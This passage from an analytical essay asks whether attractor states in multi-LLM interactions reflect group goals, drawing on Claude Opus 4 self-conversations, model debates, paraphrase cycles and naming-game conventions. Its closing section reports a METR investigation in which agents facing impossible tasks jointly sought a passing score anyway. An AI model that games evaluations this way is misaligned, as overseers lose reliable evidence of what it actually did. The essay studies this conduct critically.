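An observer has to define the state of a conversation before asking whether the models aim at a stable state. Each model reads everything written so far before it replies, so the full state is the transcript. Because the transcript grows with every turn, a conversation has, strictly speaking, no fixed points or cycles. Only some feature of the latest messages, such as their topic or style, can settle, and the observer has to choose that feature in advance. She can push the conversation by inserting one odd message, change the load by altering the standing instructions, or remove a member by giving one model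 a new partner.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known case appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Two copies of the model talked to each other, starting from open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They went on to profuse thanks, and then to spiritual or poetic messages with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji and, eventually, almost no text. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training for it.

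The 90–100% figure covers only the turn to consciousness. According to the card, "most" conversations had reached the spiritual phase by turn 30. Later accounts sometimes merge the two. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) puts the whole progression at upward of 90%. The card's word counts, from 200 conversations of 30 turns, support keeping them separate. "Consciousness" appears in every conversation, about 96 times on average, but the folded-hands emoji typical of the card's late messages appears in only 42.5%.

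These conversations all started from an invitation to do anything, so they provide little evidence about the width of the basin. Anthropic also saw the state in automated safety evaluations, which gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those conversations reached it within 50 turns, which is some evidence of equifinality. But the card doesn't show whether the rest were heading toward a different state or approaching this one more slowly.

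Ko and Geiping mention the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after 7 turns and 17 times after 30. On this account, the pair behaves like a retraining loop whose feedback is too strong, and neither copy needs to be aiming for the state they reach.

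One of Anthropic's variations fits this explanation. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about 7 turns, typically after the talk of consciousness and the thanks but before the spiritual phase. If the pair were pursuing that phase, we would expect them to continue, although they may not have known it was coming. Anthropic also showed the transcripts to Claude Opus 4, and its answers described the conversations as joyous and worth continuing. However, one copy stated this preference afterwards, and the copies that were free to continue didn't act on it.

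The topic a pair drifts to also varies by model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page summarising later experiments of this kind, lists the most common topic in 200 conversations for each model. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%), but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). The figure for Opus 4 is far below 90%, probably because this count allows only one main topic per conversation. The set-up was the same for every model, so the differences must come mostly from how Anthropic trained each one.

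### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping tested whether other models have end states of their own. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one model arguing for and the other against. They first paired each model with a copy of itself. To compare the results, they converted every message into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for messages with similar content. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic to reduce the effect of the subject.

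The debates started from similar openings but then diverged by model. When Ko and Geiping plotted the final messages, each model's messages fell in a separate region. The same pattern appeared when both copies of a model had a neutral role instead of opposite sides. Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the debates with three different random seeds, and each model ended in much the same region.

Ko and Geiping's numerical evidence is weaker than it looks. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final messages. This separation score was above 1 for all eight models, ranging from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they conclude that every region is separate from its nearest neighbour.

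But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance already includes the model's own spread. Two models with the same distribution of final messages would score 2. Suppose both end at −1 in half their debates and at +1 in the other half. Each has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance over the four possible pairs is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus all scored below 2. The nearest model to each of them was Gemini Flash, whose final messages were closer on average to the centre of that model's region than the model's own messages were. The regions may still differ, since a tight cluster can sit to one side of a broad one, but the score doesn't show that they do. The score is better evidence that Gemini Flash has a distinct region.

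Ko and Geiping describe the regions as "attractor-like", by analogy with dynamical systems. Twenty turns are enough to show that copies of a model tend to reach similar regions from similar openings, but not that they would stay there, as the long stops in Shapley's game illustrate. Claude Opus had only ten turns, because of the cost. If debates on every topic were drawn to the same attractor, the final messages on different topics should be closer together than the first ones. They were for three models, but for the other five they were farther apart. The main experiments changed the roles, seeds and partners but didn't disturb a debate in progress, so they can't show whether a pair would return to its region after a disturbance.

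### When two different models meet

A debate between two copies of a model can't show whether an end state comes from the model or from the pair, because both had the same training. Ko and Geiping therefore also paired different models and measured how far each moved from where it ended with its own copy toward its partner's usual place. A pull of 0 means that the model ended in its own usual place, and a pull of 1 means that it moved all the way to its partner's. They also measured sideways movement, away from the line between the two places, as a share of the distance between them.

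| Model | Average pull towards the partner | Average sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners moved towards it. Debates between copies of Haiku contained many remarks about the conversation, and other models made more such remarks with Haiku than with copies of themselves. The imbalance in movement varied by partner. Nemotron moved towards Haiku by 0.54 more than Haiku moved towards Nemotron, while the difference between Qwen 3.5 and Haiku was only 0.04.

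If a model resists every partner, the resistance most likely comes from its training, and Haiku's low average pull looks like an example. The sideways movement is more likely to come from the pairing, since it takes a model to a position that neither member reaches when debating its own copy. Some of that movement must be ordinary variation between debates. Even if the pairing does cause it, nothing suggests that the pair would resist being moved from the new position.

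When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. Most pairs still didn't reach a common style. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

### Paraphrases that return every second round

Chains of paraphrases avoid the problem of a growing transcript, because each round starts from the latest text alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Although a sentence can be reworded in many ways, each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier. In one example, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate switched between "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection".

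Wang and colleagues measured how similar each version was to the one two rounds before, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. By comparison, a text and its direct paraphrase had a similarity of about 0.32.

The cycle persisted through several disturbances. It continued when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when four different models took turns. They also tested editing 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the similarity only from 0.77 to 0.73, inserting or deleting words lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

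The requirement that a paraphrase differ from its input would explain the cycle. A model that has just received the wording it is most likely to produce must use its second most likely wording, and in the next round it can return to the first. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the version before the latest one and required the new text to differ from both, the chain settled into a three-step cycle. This explanation predicts that result, because the model now needs a third wording. The group didn't defend its two-step cycle when its instructions changed, which supports the equilibrium view.

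The experiment with four models shows that the cycle doesn't depend on one model's training. The models seem to favour similar wordings, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is true of many models. But the cycle can't be a goal that the chain returns to by correcting itself, because each round receives only the latest text and nothing in the chain can detect that a cycle has broken. A two-step cycle also appeared when models polished texts or translated them back and forth. In all these tasks, each step is easy to reverse.

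### A convention without a leader

Conventions are a clearer case of a group result, because one agent can't have a convention alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of one model play a *naming game*. In each step, the simulation picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees the results of its last five games. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a population.

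The researchers tried this with four models, and every population came to use a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds of the whole population, and groups of 200 agents also agreed. No agent led the process, and no payoff rewarded general agreement. The agents mostly kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent used the same letter again 99.4% of the time after a match in its first game and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

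As in the two-convention game described earlier, all the agents can settle on either option, but here both letters give the same reward. Some letters still became the convention much more often than others, even when single agents had no preference at the start. With equal rewards, we would expect each to do so about half the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this imbalance *collective bias*.

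Llama 3.1 agents developed a bias toward M over their first few games. They chose M 50.8% of the time in the first game, which is statistically no different from half, and their choices were also balanced in the second. By the third game, they chose M 56.3% of the time. The bias arises because the model responds differently to the same history when M and Q are swapped. Agents that had played M then Q and failed to match both times chose M next 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q then M and failed both times chose Q next only 45.1% of the time.

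Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from repeated interaction. Interaction is needed to bring the bias out, but those percentages are single agents' responses to particular histories, so the model already had the preference for M. Testing agents with an empty memory couldn't reveal that preference. The group's interactions produced the histories and then strengthened the bias, because agents that had encountered M more often were more likely to play it.

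### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once every agent remembered only one letter, the researchers added a *committed minority* of agents that always play the other letter. This is a load change, because the committed agents never stop playing that letter. Below a threshold size, the population settled into a mixture of the two letters, and above it everyone switched. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the group held, and the letter that usually won from a fresh start was harder to overturn. The threshold ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% for Llama 2 (16 agents in 24), which is a majority. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%.

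A calculation helps to separate what the group contributes from what the model contributes. Suppose that each ordinary agent has no preference between the letters and plays whichever one most of its last five partners used. Let m be the share of committed agents in a large population and x the share of all agents that play the new letter. Then x settles where

x = m + (1 − m)·P(x)

P(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

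Here P(x) is the chance that at least three of five partners played the new letter. If 10% of the agents are committed, x, the share playing the new letter, settles at about 11%. If more than about 17% are committed, there is no solution below one half, and x climbs until everyone plays the new letter.

A group of agents that only copy their partners can resist a committed tenth of its members indefinitely. This resistance belongs to the group, since a single agent whose partners were all committed would switch at once, but no agent is trying to keep the old letter. Both 2% and 67% are far from 17%, which suggests that the models' own preferences account for much of the difference between them. Copying alone can't explain the 67% figure, because copiers would follow any majority.

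Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the stronger letter's basin as both larger and deeper. Their results support this for the groups they tested, since the stronger letter wins more often from a fresh start and takes a larger committed minority to overturn. The weaker letter sometimes has hardly any basin. Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on it switched to the stronger letter without any committed agents, so their agreement on the weaker letter was not stable.

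### Whether the agents already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions arise spontaneously. The models' training data probably included research on such games, so the agents may be reproducing a result from it. They gave the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it reminded them of. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes a matched letter more likely to match again.

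If each agent expected the whole population to agree and played to bring that about, general agreement would be a goal that the members share. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. In five trials per model, every answer was one player. They add that if each pair kept to its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the population would never agree.

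The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were aiming at general agreement. It is less conclusive about where their habits come from, because a model's answers about a game needn't match what drives its play. But the equilibrium view doesn't depend on whether the models picked up the habit of repeating a successful choice from research papers or from ordinary text. That habit and the random pairing are enough to explain why all the agents end up using the same letter.

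### The missing tests

The main experiments in these studies didn't include the tests that would best distinguish the two views. The table lists some of these tests, along with others that would show only that a state is an attractor.

| Case | To show an attractor | To show a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4 | Insert several unrelated messages in the spiritual phase and see whether it resumes | Filter out all talk of consciousness, the usual route, and see whether the pair still reaches the spiritual phase |
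| Debates | Run them for several hundred turns and replace some messages partway | Forbid one model its usual style and see whether its partner finds a way to restore it |
| Paraphrasing | Start from several wordings of one sentence and see whether they reach the same cycle | Not possible while each round sees only the latest text |
| Conventions | Make a third of the agents switch letters for one round, then release them | Hide the partners' choices and see whether the agents agree by some other means |

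In the last test, an agent with two letters to choose from can work out its partner's hidden choice from its own score, since a gain of 100 means that the partner played the same letter and a loss of 50 means that it played the other one. As in the kettle market, the observer would first have to check that agents weren't already using their scores this way. With ten letters, a loss doesn't reveal which letter the partner played, so using the scores would be much harder.

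Another test would be to remove the committed agents after a population has switched letters. Agents that only copy their partners would keep using the new letter. A return to the old letter would show that something still favoured it, but an observer would have to rule out the model's own preference, as measured in the two-letter game, before attributing the return to a goal of the group.

An observer could also run Riedl's test for group-level coordination on these groups, with the limits described earlier.

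### When agents tell one another what they want

In all these cases, an observer has to infer any shared purpose from the state the group reaches. She has more evidence when agents write to one another about their plans. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages openly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents with impossible tasks shared the objective of obtaining a passing score anyway. It also concluded that some agents risked failing their own task to produce information for the "collective".

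None of the conversations or naming games offers evidence of that second kind. An agent in the naming game earns points by matching its partner, so its behaviour is equally consistent with agents acting separately. Accepting a likely loss to benefit others is closer to the driver who stops to lift a barrier and then takes her usual route. METR's conclusion also has limits, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and says these agents are often unreliable. The members also held the objective METR describes, so it is a shared goal and not one that belongs only to the group.
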